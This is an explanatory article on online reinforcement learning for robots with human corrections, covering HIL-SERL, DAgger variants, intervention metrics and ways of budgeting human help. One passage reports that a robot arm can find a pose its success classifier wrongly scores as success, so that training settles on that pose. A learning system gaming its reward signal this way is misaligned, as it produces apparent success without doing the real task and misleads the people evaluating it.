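# Limited human intervention in online reinforcement learning for robots: how corrections are counted, used and read as evidence

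## What happens when a person corrects a robot that is still learning?

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error: the machine acts, a reward scores the result, and an algorithm adjusts the machine's behaviour so that good results become more common. Online reinforcement learning for robots does this on the physical robot while it works. This is slow and wears down the equipment, so many research groups have a person watch the robot, take over for a few seconds when something goes wrong, and then hand control back. Each takeover is called an intervention, and the actions the person supplies during it are called a correction. Supervising the robot takes up a person's time, so researchers want to know how little human attention is enough, how the algorithm should use it, and what the record of takeovers shows about the robot's weaknesses.

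In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Luo, Xu and colleagues trained a robot arm to push a memory card into its slot on a computer motherboard. The arm has to line the card up with narrow openings at both ends of the slot, then press hard enough to seat it, but slightly too much force tilts the card in the gripper. Many later groups build on their system, HIL-SERL (human-in-the-loop sample-efficient robotic reinforcement learning), or compare against it.

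### A session with the memory card

Before the robot starts learning, someone has to define success. The operator steers the arm with a SpaceMouse, a 3D mouse with a knob that moves and twists in every direction, and presses its button whenever the memory card sits properly in the slot. This typically produces some 200 camera images of success and 1,000 of failure in about five minutes. A small neural network, the success classifier, is trained on these images to recognise success in new ones, and for the memory card it was right 97% of the time. During training, the robot gets a reward when the classifier detects success and nothing otherwise. With this sparse reward, engineers don't have to write a formula for "nearly in", but the robot gets no information about whether one failure came closer than another. Classifier errors also make the reward wrong. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2025),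 who use the same kind of reward in *ConRFT*, warn that the arm can find a pose that the classifier mistakes for success, and training then settles on that pose.

Next the operator records demonstrations, complete insertions steered by hand. HIL-SERL normally uses 20 to 30 of them; the memory card took 20.

Then the robot starts practising. The system reads the state ten times a second. The state consists of two small images from cameras on the wrist, the gripper's position and velocity, and the forces on it. The policy, another neural network, turns the state into an action, which here is six numbers that set how the gripper moves and rotates. Each attempt at the task, called an episode, lasts at most 100 steps, or ten seconds. A scripted motion then resets the arm to a slightly different starting position.

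Early in training, the policy performs badly. For example, the arm may drift to one side and press the card against the rim of the slot. When the operator pushes the SpaceMouse, the operator's commands replace the policy's from that step on. The operator lifts the card, realigns it and lets go of the mouse, and the policy resumes control. This can happen several times in an episode. Takeovers are frequent at first and become less so as the policy improves. Luo and colleagues found that the robot learned faster when the operator made specific corrections and otherwise left it to explore.

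The training data listed for this task is 32,000 steps, or about 53 minutes of motion at ten steps a second. The whole session took an hour and a half, including resets, pauses and computation. The finished policy inserted the card in all 100 test attempts.

### What the algorithm does with a correction

The quantity that training tries to make as large as possible is the expected discounted return:

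$$E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

Here $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, $r$ is the reward, $H$ is the last step, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor slightly below one. The objective is the total reward in an episode, averaged over many episodes, with each reward multiplied by $\gamma$ once for every step it took to arrive. This discounting favors faster successes without a separate reward for speed. For the memory card $\gamma$ was 0.97, so a success after three seconds counts for about 0.40 and a success after ten seconds for about 0.05.

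A reward that arrives only at the end says little about which of the earlier actions deserve the credit. For that the system trains a second network, the critic or Q-function, $Q(s,a)$, which estimates the discounted reward that will follow if the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$ and the policy then carries on. The critic learns by comparing its estimate with a target one step further along:

$$y = r(s,a) + \gamma\,E_{a'\sim\pi}\left[Q_{\bar\phi}(s',a')\right]$$

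The target $y$ is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the next state $s'$, assuming that the current policy $\pi$ picks the next action $a'$. The bar in $Q_{\bar\phi}$ marks a delayed copy of the critic, which keeps the target from shifting at every update. Training reduces the squared difference between $Q(s,a)$ and $y$. If the last push seats the card and ends the episode, its target is 1. Once the critic has learned this value, a good action one step earlier has a target of 0.97, the one before it 0.94, and so on back to the start. Meanwhile, the algorithm adjusts the policy towards actions with high $Q$ values, with a small bonus for randomness to maintain exploration.

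The target does not depend on who chose $a$, so the update is equally valid whether the operator or an old version of the policy chose the action. Learning with this property is called off-policy. It lets the system use the same calculation for corrections and for the robot's own attempts. It also lets the system reuse old experience, which it stores in a replay buffer and samples in small batches.

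HIL-SERL has two such buffers. The demonstration buffer starts with the 20 demonstrations, and the RL buffer collects what happens during practice. Corrections go into both, while the robot's own steps, before and after a takeover, go only into the RL buffer. Each training batch takes half its samples from each buffer, so training draws any given step in the much smaller demonstration buffer far more often. If that buffer holds 4,000 steps and the RL buffer 32,000, training draws a step in the smaller buffer eight times as often as one in the larger. It draws a correction, which sits in both, nine times as often as one of the robot's own steps. A few minutes of human help in an hour of practice can therefore have a large influence on training, even though no one assigns the corrections extra weight.

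The half-and-half rule comes from RLPD, an algorithm introduced in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2023). The paper reports that results were not very sensitive to the exact split. Taking only a quarter of each batch from old data helped slightly on one simulated walking task but somewhat reduced efficiency where rewards were sparse.

Luo and colleagues advise operators against repeatedly making long takeovers that carry the task through to success, because these lead the critic to overestimate values and can destabilise training, especially early on. This is probably because the buffers fill with successes the policy had no part in, while the critic is trained on too few of the policy's own failures from the same positions.

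### Why the robot cannot simply practise alone

With a sparse reward, a policy that never succeeds has nothing to learn from. When Luo and colleagues removed both the demonstrations and the corrections, the success rate was zero on all three tasks they tried. They connect this to a general result in learning theory that the number of samples needed to find the best policy grows with the number of possible states and actions and with the length of the task, eventually making training on a real robot impractical.

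*Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) explains why real-robot learning is so short of data by contrasting it with simulation, where many copies of a robot can practise at once. A real arm produces one second of experience per second, and someone or something has to put the parts back after every attempt. Each run also wears the hardware, as *BEE* (2026) points out. These demands grow with the complexity of the machine. *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026) finds that the method that works within hours for simple grippers is substantially more demanding for a robot hand that can move in 16 independent ways.

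Exploration can also break things. *SERL* (Luo, Hu and colleagues, 2024), the predecessor of HIL-SERL, notes that when a robot inserts a circuit board, a stiff controller can bend the fragile pins, while a soft one may struggle to move the board into place quickly. In both systems the policy sends target positions to a low-level controller that acts like a spring, pulling the gripper towards the target. A distant target makes it pull hard, which causes a hard collision if the part is already touching something. The engineers therefore cap the distance between gripper and target, which caps the force. The cap keeps random actions from doing serious damage but doesn't make them useful. It also can't free an arm that has wedged itself into a corner, so the operator has to step in to do that.

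### Why copying the person is not enough

If a person can do the task with a 3D mouse, an alternative to using rewards is to train the policy to copy the person's demonstrations. This is behavioural cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning. Its weakness is that demonstrations cover only the states a competent person visits. After one small error, the policy is in a slightly unfamiliar state, where its next action is less reliable, so errors compound. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that if the policy errs with probability $\epsilon$ in the expert's own states, the expected number of mistakes over $T$ steps can grow as fast as $T^2\epsilon$. With a 1% error rate and a 100-step episode, the expected number of mistakes is one without compounding, but 100, or one at every step, in the worst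 case.

Their remedy was DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The learner runs its current policy, the expert labels each state it reaches with the action the expert would have taken, and the policy retrains on these labels together with all the earlier data. Mistakes then grow roughly in line with $T$, provided that the expert could readily recover from a typical error, such as a misaligned card but not a bent pin. But people find it awkward to label actions when they are not in control. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, observed that people steer by feedback, and that when control keeps switching between human and machine, the vehicle seems to lag and the human's labels get worse. In their human-gated version, the expert decides when to take over and keeps sole control until handing it back. Only those recovery stretches become training data. They tested it on a car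 weaving between stationary, simulated vehicles. In simulation, it learned faster and more steadily than DAgger or cloning, and the experts supplied fewer labels in the last training round because the policy was avoiding dangerous situations. The method assumes an expert who can spot danger and react quickly, which Kelly and colleagues acknowledge rules out some applications.

Both methods still copy the person, including any clumsy corrections. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a crash. The car should learn to avoid that situation rather than to slam on the brakes. *RLIF* runs reinforcement learning on data from takeovers and treats each takeover as a penalty on the step before it, with no other reward. *Res-HIL* (2026) traces the idea of combining interventions with reinforcement learning to earlier work on robot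 navigation. For manipulation, SERL had already combined demonstrations with a task reward, and HIL-SERL added live corrections. HIL-SERL's critic uses the person's actions as evidence, along with the autonomous attempts that HG-DAgger leaves out of its training data. With comparable human help, the final reward-driven policies performed much better than an HG-DAgger baseline.

### Starting from a pretrained model

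HIL-SERL trains a new policy from scratch for each task, though its image-processing network is pretrained. Since 2025, many groups have instead started from a vision-language-action (VLA) model, a large policy that is pretrained on robot data and outputs actions based on camera images and a written instruction.

Chen and colleagues first tuned such a model on 20 to 30 demonstrations per task, then ran a loop much like HIL-SERL's. Across eight tasks, their policy's average success rate rose from 39.4% to 96.3% during the online phase. HIL-SERL, starting from zero and given the same number of episodes, reached 31.9%, and its early exploration caused more collisions. The comparison is about speed: sessions averaged 49 minutes, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that HIL-SERL can eventually reach a similar success rate, usually after more than two hours.

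Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), at the company Physical Intelligence, pretrained the model in *π\*0.6* on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. They then improved it in rounds rather than continuously, collecting a batch of attempts and corrections and retraining each time. They expect human corrections to help less than DAgger theory implies. In their experience, corrections fix large mistakes and get the robot past points it would never get past alone, but taking over is disruptive, operators are inconsistent, and corrections do little for subtle qualities such as speed. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning while Deploying*, returned to continuous updates, using data from 16 two-armed robots to train one shared policy for eight tasks, with the option for humans to take over.

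Other recent systems, including *Res-HIL*, *BEE* and *Q-OIL* (2026), freeze the large pretrained policy and train a small residual policy that adjusts its actions. *Q-OIL* trains the base model on 25 demonstrations per task before freezing it, and all online learning then takes place in the residual policy. Performance therefore depends heavily on the starting policy. When Luo and colleagues applied an older residual method to a cloned policy, it scored zero on the memory card task, which they attributed to the weakness of the cloned policy.

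The operator's work also depends on what the robot can already do. Early in a HIL-SERL session, a takeover often shows the robot how to do a task it has never completed. In *Q-OIL*, the supervisor steps in when a robot that already has some skill at the task gets stuck or stops making progress. A run that starts from a pretrained model may therefore need few takeovers even before online learning has had any effect.

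## How is human intervention counted?

During training, the control software logs whether a human or the policy was in control at each time step, and most published figures for human effort come from that log. In a run of $N$ episodes, episode $i$ lasts $T_i$ steps, of which $u_i$ are under human control, and contains $c_i$ takeovers. Researchers combine these numbers in different ways, and which of two training runs appears to have needed less help can depend on the method they choose.

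### Takeovers and human-controlled steps

The number of takeovers, $\sum_i c_i$, is the easiest figure to collect, but it counts a half-second nudge the same as a thirty-second rescue. In HIL-SERL sessions, Luo and colleagues took over for long stretches early on and for shorter ones once the policy needed only small fixes. A count of takeovers would not show that part of the improvement.

The number of human-controlled steps, $\sum_i u_i$, reflects how long interventions last, and dividing it by the number of steps per second gives that time in seconds. *Harnessing human expertise for high-precision robotic assembly in industrialized construction* (2026) calculates minutes of human effort this way for a simulated assembly robot. At ten steps per second, 600 human-controlled steps equal one minute.

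Ai, Luey and colleagues (2026), in *I3L*, measured human intervention in three ways. They trained robots on eight tasks and retrained each policy after every round of corrections. Between the first round and the fourth, the average number of takeovers per episode fell by 63.4%, the fraction of steps under human control by 69.5%, and the time under human control per episode by 72.0%. The differences between these figures suggest that takeovers also became shorter, and that episodes became slightly shorter. The abstract gives only the 72.0% figure.

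Which steps count as "human-controlled" depends on engineering choices. In *I3L*, the operator of a real robot takes over by touching the grip of a small replica of the robot's arm. On one robot, human control continues for half a second after the operator lets go, so that a brief loss of contact doesn't accidentally return control to the policy. A half-second touch is therefore logged as a takeover of about one second. On another robot, the commands shift gradually from the policy's to the person's over the first two seconds of a takeover, so the early steps mix the two.

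Papers also differ in what they count as an intervention. In *UniIntervene++* (2026), software provides some of the corrections. Its human intervention rate covers only the steps that a person controls, and a separate figure gives the share of time under each kind of automated control. The survey *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) defines an intervention rate that also includes steps on which the robot stops or asks for help, so a robot could have a high rate even if no one ever steered it.

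### Averaging over episodes or pooling the steps

The intervention rate is the fraction of human-controlled steps in each episode, averaged over episodes:

$$\text{intervention rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{u_i}{T_i}$$

Luo and colleagues (HIL-SERL) and Luo, Wang and colleagues (*ReF-HIL*, 2026) both plot this as a running average over 20 episodes. One episode entirely under human control therefore adds five percentage points, and the curve reaches zero only after 20 consecutive episodes without a takeover.

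Intervention coverage pools the steps of all episodes before dividing:

$$\text{intervention coverage} = \frac{\sum_{i} u_i}{\sum_{i} T_i}$$

In *Hierarchical Residual Policy Learning for Real-World Mobile Manipulation with Sparse Human Guidance*, Gong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report human corrections as a share of all the data collected.

The two measures agree if every episode has the same length. In practice, a successful episode ends as soon as the task is done, while a failed one often runs to the time limit. Suppose that two runs each contain eight successes of 40 steps and two failures of 100 steps, for a total of 520 steps. In the first run, the operator controls 10 steps of every successful episode and none of the failed ones. The intervention rate is 20% (eight episodes at 25% and two at zero), while coverage is 80 steps out of 520, or 15.4%. In the second run, the operator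 intervenes only in the two failed episodes, controlling 50 steps of each in an unsuccessful attempt to rescue it. The rate is now 10% and coverage is 19.2%. The first run needed twice as much help as the second when measured by the rate, even though its operator controlled 80 steps rather than 100.

*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) reports averages over successful episodes only, because a weak policy that keeps hitting the time limit would otherwise distort the figures. This leaves out all the work that went into failed episodes, so human effort in the second run would be counted as zero. The paper's supplement gives totals for all episodes.

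The stretch of training that a figure covers matters as much as the formula. *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* pools steps over the latest five episodes. Its largest reported saving, 84% on a drawer-pulling task, compares rates of 1.8% and 11.3% at the end of training, so it doesn't measure the operator's total work. A cumulative figure includes earlier work but is slow to show changes. Ai and colleagues had three operators each train a robot to hang a mug on a rack over three rounds, and pooled each operator's steps from the start. One operator's cumulative share fell from 34.6% after the first round to 19.9% after the third. If the rounds were about equally long, that operator's share in the last two rounds averaged about 12.5%. The other two operators started at 16.1% and 16.4%, less than half the first operator's starting share.

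### Episodes with any takeover

Someone planning to deploy a robot may care most about how often it needs a person at all. The share of episodes with at least one takeover answers that:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[c_i>0]$$

The bracket equals 1 if the episode contains a takeover and 0 otherwise. By the end of the mug study, 45% to 60% of each operator's episodes had included a takeover.

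The share of episodes with a takeover doesn't show the number or length of takeovers in an episode, and it makes policies look worse on long tasks. The tasks in *I3L* have between two and six stages. If each stage had an independent 10% chance of needing help, 19% of episodes would include a takeover on a two-stage task and 47% on a six-stage task. An episode without a takeover may also have failed, so this share cannot replace a success rate.

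### What a switch costs

None of these measures includes the effort of switching attention. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, list three costs of a correction to the person who gives it: it interrupts other work, changing control back and forth takes time, and so does the correction itself. In *ThriftyDAgger*, Hoque and colleagues turn the second and third into a definition of supervisor burden:

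$$B = C\,(L + I)$$

$C$ is the expected number of switches from robot to human control in an episode. $I$ is the expected number of actions the person takes per takeover, and $L$ is the total time lost per takeover in switching control to the person and back. Both $I$ and $L$ are measured in time steps.

The formula can reverse a ranking based on coverage. For example, two operators each supervise a robot for 30 minutes at ten steps a second, or 18,000 steps. Operator A makes a few long takeovers and operator B makes many short ones, and each takeover adds five seconds of switching time.

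| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Takeovers | 12 | 60 |
| Length of each | 30 s | 3 s |
| Time in control | 360 s | 180 s |
| Intervention coverage | 20% | 10% |
| Time lost to switching | 60 s | 300 s |
| Supervisor burden | 420 s | 480 s |
| Time spent watching the robot | 1,800 s | 1,800 s |

B did half as much work as A measured by coverage, but more measured by supervisor burden. The order changes when a switch takes 3.75 seconds, so the comparison depends on switching time, which the control log doesn't contain.

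The same thing happens with real data. On a simulated task in which a robot threads a ring over a peg, ThriftyDAgger needed fewer takeovers per successful training episode than LazyDAgger (0.88 against 1.46) but more than three times as many human actions (43.6 against 13.2). Under the formula, ThriftyDAgger's burden is lower only if each switch counts as more than about 52 time steps, in a task where an episode lasts at most 175.

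Supervisor burden, in the last row of the table, suits robot-gated systems, where the person can do something else until the robot signals for help. In a human-gated system such as HIL-SERL, the person has to watch the whole time to know when to step in. In that case, both operators spent 30 minutes supervising, and the difference between 420 and 480 seconds reflects how tiring the work was more than how long it took.

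Hoque and colleagues also measured attention more directly, by giving people a second task. Ten participants supervised three simulated robots and played a card memory game whenever no robot needed them. They found an average of 33.0 pairs with ThriftyDAgger, and 20.9 and 17.7 with two earlier robot-gated methods. The human-gated HG-DAgger had no score because participants had to watch the robots and could not play.

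### Counting resets instead

In research on robots that practise unattended, "intervention" has usually meant putting the robot and its objects back in a starting position. *Leave no Trace* (2017) counts these manual resets and weights them equally, though it acknowledges that some are more burdensome than others.

Sharma, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning*, built EARL, a benchmark of six simulated tasks, around this idea. They model occasional interventions as a small probability $\epsilon$, at every step, that the scene returns to a starting state instead of responding to the robot's action, so a reset comes every $1/\epsilon$ steps on average. Ordinary training resets the scene every 100 to 1,000 steps, whereas EARL resets it at fixed intervals of 100,000 to 400,000 steps, depending on the task. At ten steps a second, EARL's intervals would last about 3 to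 11 hours. HIL-SERL's memory card session lasted 32,000 steps, so it would have ended before the first EARL reset. Because its episodes were limited to 100 steps, the session actually used several hundred resets, though a script carried them out.

Frequent resets make learning much easier. On EARL's peg-insertion task, a standard algorithm with frequent resets reached the maximum score of 1.00, while the best of three methods designed to work without them reached 0.02. Intervention rates exclude resets and EARL's count excludes takeovers, so a run can score zero on one measure while depending heavily on the help counted by the other.

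*When to Ask for Help* (2022) counts resets and labels separately. The labels, which a person supplies on request, indicate whether the robot can still recover from a given situation. Separate counts avoid the need to decide how many labels are worth one reset.

### Help that the takeover log omits

The time an operator spends watching the robot is usually the largest omission from counts of human intervention. *Mulligan* (2026) is unusual in reporting both operator hours and the share of steps under human control. In one experiment, an operator joined a run that had already begun to succeed and spent 3.1 hours on it, controlling 15.6% of steps. If that share held throughout, the operator steered for about 29 minutes and presumably spent most of the remaining 2.6 hours watching.

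Larger installations may divide the work between operators. In *HELP* (2026), a teleoperator takes over whichever robot needs it from a virtual-reality station, while a floor operator watches the robots on site, resets them and can order a takeover. The takeover log covers only the teleoperator's corrections.

Demonstrations can take up most of the operator's time. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) describes a method that learns hard tasks by reversing easier ones, and its operator times include both demonstrations and recovery from failed resets. A disk-handling task took 997 seconds of operator time, compared with 2,077 seconds to demonstrate the hard version directly. Recovery took at most 45 seconds on any task, so demonstrations made up more than 95% of the operator's time on the disk task. Counting only the help given during autonomous practice would make the method appear to need almost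 no operator time.

Human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning also needs human work besides corrections. HIL-SERL needs labelled images and demonstrations before practice starts, and some tasks also need resets by hand. Luo and colleagues list what their training times include, and the preparation isn't on the list. The "active training time" in *ReF-HIL* excludes pretraining. Operators also mark states from which the robot cannot recover, and these marks help train the critic but aren't counted in the intervention rate.

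Stopping a hopeless attempt is another kind of help that adds no human-controlled steps. *Mulligan* includes training sessions in which the operator could end failing episodes. Ending them early saves robot time and changes the other figures. In the first ten-episode run above, stopping both failures after 40 steps would raise coverage from 15.4% to 20%, although the operator steered no more.

### What a paper should report

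A paper should report at least four totals for the whole run (episodes, time steps, human-controlled steps and takeovers) and the number of steps per second, so that readers can compare its human effort with that of other papers. From these figures, readers can calculate coverage, the average length of a takeover, and the supervisor burden for any switching cost they consider realistic. If the paper also plots an intervention rate, it should state how many episodes are averaged for each point.

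The remaining information cannot be taken from the log, so the paper should state how many minutes people spent with the robot, including time spent only watching, and separately how much time went into demonstrations, labelling and manual resets. It should also give the number of stops, the number of operators and the rule they followed for taking over. In the mug study, a change of operator alone doubled the starting figure. If the experiment had an intervention budget, the paper should say what counted against it, because this can differ from the number of interventions in the results. *Learning Multi-Timescale Interventions under Safety and Resource Constraints*, by Mguni, Yang and colleagues, makes this point about automatic controllers.

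*RoboLineage* (2026), a paper on handling robot training data, shows how to report operator time. Its operators worked through 12 matched sessions of 30 robot runs each, with and without the software being tested. The reported time covers setup, data collection, review, preparation for training, and any waiting that kept the operator from other work. It excludes computing time, hardware debugging and the one-time work of connecting a new training system. The paper lists these exclusions beside the results.

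## How can the amount of human help be limited?

An intervention budget can mean either the total amount of human help that researchers report after training or a limit enforced while the robot is learning. Software can enforce a limit by rationing the robot's requests or by blocking further help once the limit is reached. In recent papers on robot arms, the budget is mostly just a reported total. Enforced limits come largely from studies of games, simulations and robots whose policy no longer changes.

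Under an enforced limit, the allowance of human help may run out just as the robot gets into a dangerous state. A threshold tuned on an early policy may also not suit a later one.

### Budgets that nobody enforces

Gong and colleagues describe an intervention budget for their mobile robot, measured as intervention coverage. The operator's instructions were to step in when failure was close but still avoidable, for example when the gripper began to let go of an object before lining it up with a plate. Coverage stayed below 20% on every task and fell from 15–20% early in training to 0–3% near the end. The 20% figure is therefore a measure of how much help the operator gave under these instructions. To keep comparisons fair, one operator supervised every run without knowing which method was training.

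Other papers limit how much the robot practices but not how much the human helps. *BEE* gives every method 90 episodes on each of its three real-world tasks, and the operator takes over whenever the robot is about to fail in a way it can't recover from. Two methods can use the same 90 episodes but require very different amounts of human work. In *UniIntervene++*, under matched training budgets, people controlled 54% of the steps with HIL-SERL and less than 1% with the new method.

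*Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) comes closer to rationing help by giving the operator a written procedure. After a severe deviation, the operator lets the robot explore within safety boundaries until the episode times out. If five episodes in a row fail, the operator performs the whole next episode by hand. The researchers wrote the procedure because the timing of takeovers strongly affected learning, particularly for HIL-SERL and ConRFT. They concede that operators can't follow it strictly while they work.

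### Advice as a limited resource

The idea of a fixed allowance predates these robots. In Torrey and Taylor's *Teaching on a Budget* (2013), one program taught another by suggesting actions, but could make only a limited number of suggestions. They tested this on Pac-Man and on Mountain Car, a simple task in which a car must build up momentum to climb a hill. The same amount of advice had different effects depending on when the teacher gave it. Setting a budget therefore involves deciding when to give help as well as how much to allow.

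Fachantidis, Taylor and Vlahavas (2017), in *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents*, continued this work on Pac-Man and treated how to use the budget as something a teacher could learn. They also found that a good average score isn't enough to identify a good adviser, because how much the adviser's scores vary relative to that average also matters.

### A target rate of requests

ThriftyDAgger, the robot-gated method by Hoque and colleagues, lets the supervisor set a budget $\alpha$, the share of time steps at which the robot should request help. The algorithm limits requests because supervisor burden, which would be the better target, is hard to optimise directly.

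The robot requests help in states that are either novel or risky. To measure novelty, the researchers train five copies of the policy on different random samples of the human's data and check how much their actions disagree. To measure risk, they train a critic to estimate the probability that the robot will complete the task from its current state:

$$\text{Risk}(s,a) = 1 - \hat{Q}(s,a)$$

Strictly, $\hat{Q}$ is a discounted probability, but the discount factor is 0.9999, so this barely matters. The two measures complement each other because a robot threading a ring over a peg may have been in that situation many times and still be likely to fail.

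The budget then sets the thresholds. The algorithm collects the risk scores of all the states the robot has visited and places the threshold at their $(1-\alpha)$ quantile, the value that a share $\alpha$ of the scores exceed. Suppose that the robot has visited ten states with these scores:

0.05, 0.10, 0.12, 0.18, 0.25, 0.30, 0.41, 0.55, 0.72, 0.90

With $\alpha = 0.2$, the threshold is the 0.8 quantile of the scores, which is 0.55 because eight of the ten scores are 0.55 or lower. The robot requests help in the two states with higher scores. The algorithm finds the novelty threshold in the same way and recomputes both thresholds after every episode.

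This largely solves the problem of outdated thresholds, but it keeps the rate of requests constant rather than the level of risk that triggers them. If the policy improves and every score in the list halves, the threshold drops to 0.275 and the robot still requests help in two states. One of them has a risk of 0.36, although the robot earlier handled a state with a risk of 0.41 by itself. With a bad policy, the robot requests too little help. If the ten scores ran from 0.60 to 0.98, it would still request help only in the two worst states and would act alone in the other eight, where it fails more often than it succeeds.

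The allowance can't run out in the middle of an episode, because the thresholds are fixed until the episode ends. A robot that keeps entering states above them keeps getting help, even if it exceeds the target $\alpha$. The total can also exceed $\alpha$ because the novelty and risk tests each get the full share. On the ring task, Hoque and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1% and measured 1.15% for novelty and 0.79% for risk.

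A robot that rarely asks for help can still spend much of its time under human control. Once the person has control, the robot takes it back only when its risk is below the median of all visited states and its proposed action is close to the person's. In the example, help starts when the risk rises above 0.55 and continues at least until it falls below 0.275. The gap between these thresholds prevents control from switching rapidly back and forth, but it makes takeovers long. With a budget of 1%, the person took over 84 times in 10,000 steps of the ring task and controlled the robot for 4,153 of them, an intervention coverage of 41.5%. Coverage was 17% with HG-DAgger, in which the person decides when to take over.

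In the main result, the final ThriftyDAgger policy succeeded without help in 73 of 100 attempts and the HG-DAgger policy in 57. Hoque and colleagues attribute the difference to the choice of when the human took control, but the ThriftyDAgger policy also learned from over 50% more human actions, counting the initial demonstrations, which may explain part of the difference. When a surgical robot learned to route a cable, the two methods used similar amounts of human control and had similar results, with ThriftyDAgger succeeding in 12 of 15 attempts and HG-DAgger in 10.

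### A hard cap

A cap sets a maximum number of takeovers in advance. *On Optimizing Interventions in Shared Autonomy* (Tan, Koleczek and colleagues, 2021) shows how a learner can plan around one. In its experiments the roles are reversed: a software copilot overrides a simulated human player in a video game, and the cap preserves the player's control. The same method would suit a robot that requests help from a person.

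The method makes the remaining budget part of the state:

$$s^b = [s,\ a^h,\ b]$$

Here $s$ is the state of the game, $a^h$ is the action the player has just chosen, and $b$ is the number of overrides left. Each override lowers $b$ by one. When $b$ reaches zero, the player's action always goes through, and the copilot receives a penalty if it tries to override anyway. The copilot needs $b$ as an input because the best decision depends on it. For example, correcting a slight tilt of a spacecraft may be worth an override when 20 are left, but it is better to save the last one for the landing.

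Tan and colleagues tested a cap on overrides per game in Lunar Lander, where the player has up to 1,000 steps to land a spacecraft without crashing. The cap worked about as well as an earlier method for three of the four simulated players. It did extremely poorly for the fourth, a slow-reacting player who repeated the previous action 80% of the time, because those games lasted much longer. Fifty overrides cover 20% of a 250-step game but only 5% of a 1,000-step game. A robot early in training would have the same problem. Its failed attempts often run to the time limit, so it would get the least help per step when it needs help most.

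Under a hard cap, the copilot cannot intervene once the budget is exhausted ($b = 0$), even to stop the spacecraft from crashing. On a real robot, emergency stops would have to be exempt. The cap also stays the same as the policy improves, unless someone lowers it.

### A price per request

The designer can penalize help instead of capping it. Tan and colleagues subtract a fixed penalty $\lambda$ from the reward at every override, so the copilot learns to intervene only when that improves the outcome by more than $\lambda$. If a robot receives a reward of 1 for success and a penalty of 0.1 per request, then, ignoring discounting, requesting help increases its expected total reward when the help raises the chance of success from 50% to 90%, but not from 50% to 55%.

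In the experiments, a well-chosen penalty for overrides gave the best results with the fewest overrides. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the copilot brought a simulated player to nearly the best achievable score by overriding 21% of the actions. The right penalty is hard to choose because it depends on the scale of the reward. A penalty of 0.1 is substantial if success earns a reward of 1 but trivial if it earns 100.

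Tan and colleagues therefore also let the price adjust itself. The user sets a target rate $c$, and the algorithm updates the price after every step:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda + \eta\,(I - c)$$

$I$ is 1 if the copilot intervened at that step and 0 otherwise, and $\eta$ is a small step size. With a target of 10%, each intervention raises the penalty for intervening by $0.9\eta$, and each step without one lowers it by $0.1\eta$. The changes cancel out when the copilot intervenes at one step in ten. In practice the copilot tended to intervene often whatever the target was, and Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't suit users who want very little intervention.

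If each request for help carries a fixed penalty, help is always available, but its total amount is unbounded. The robot requests help in a dangerous state because the benefit outweighs the penalty, provided that the critic's estimates reflect the danger. A penalty also copes fairly well with a changing policy. As the robot improves, it benefits less from help while the penalty stays the same, so it makes fewer requests, as long as the estimate of that benefit is up to date.

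### A statistical bound on the help rate

*Risk-Calibrated Human-Robot Interaction via Set-Valued Intent Prediction* (Lidard, Pham and colleagues, 2024) sets a limit on the help rate that holds with a stated probability. In one task, a robot sorts objects into bins according to a rule that only the person knows. A toy crab clearly belongs with the toys, but a carrot could go with the vegetables or with the orange objects. A prediction model gives each possible rule a confidence score, and the robot keeps the rules that score above a threshold. It acts if those rules all lead to the same action and otherwise asks the person.

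A low threshold keeps more rules under consideration, so the robot asks more questions. To choose a threshold, the researchers collect 400 example scenarios and count how often the robot would ask for help at each candidate threshold. They accept a threshold only if the count is low enough to rule out, at a 1% significance level, that the true help rate exceeds the limit. If the limit is 30% and the robot asks in 88 of the 400 scenarios (22%), the threshold passes, because a true rate of 30% would almost never produce so few requests. If the robot asks in 100 scenarios (25%), the threshold fails, because a true rate of 30% would produce 100 or fewer requests between 1% and 2% of the time. The actual test is slightly stricter than this and also corrects for the number of thresholds tried.

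The same procedure limits how often the correct action is missing from the robot's options. With a weak prediction model, there may be no setting that satisfies both limits, as the procedure requires. On tasks with several steps, a wrong action can take the robot into situations unlike the examples, which weakens the bound. To guarantee a help rate of at most 30% while allowing 15% of runs to go wrong, the researchers have to calibrate for a help rate of 15%.

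In a simulation where two cars had to avoid meeting in a narrow hallway, the calibrated robot asked for help in 27% of runs and succeeded in 86%. An earlier method that did not limit the help rate asked in 58% and succeeded in 87%. A robot that never asked succeeded in 59%.

The bound is an average over many scenarios, so the robot doesn't lose access to help after a run of difficult cases. However, it can make a confident mistake, because it doesn't ask for help when only one option is left in its set. A more basic problem for a robot that is still learning is that the guarantee assumes a fixed prediction model and new scenarios that resemble the examples, while online learning changes the policy every few minutes. Each change would require a new calibration, and collecting the examples on real hardware took Lidard and colleagues about eight hours, far longer than HIL-SERL's whole memory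 card session.

### Requests when progress stalls

*Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muraleedharan and Anamika J H, 2025) combines a cap on help with a trigger based on progress. Its method, SPARQ, requests help if performance has dropped by more than a set amount or hasn't improved for a set number of steps. It does so only if some of the budget remains and a waiting period has passed since the last request. An expert's action then replaces the robot's for one step. The human supervisors in *Q-OIL* responded to a similar cue.

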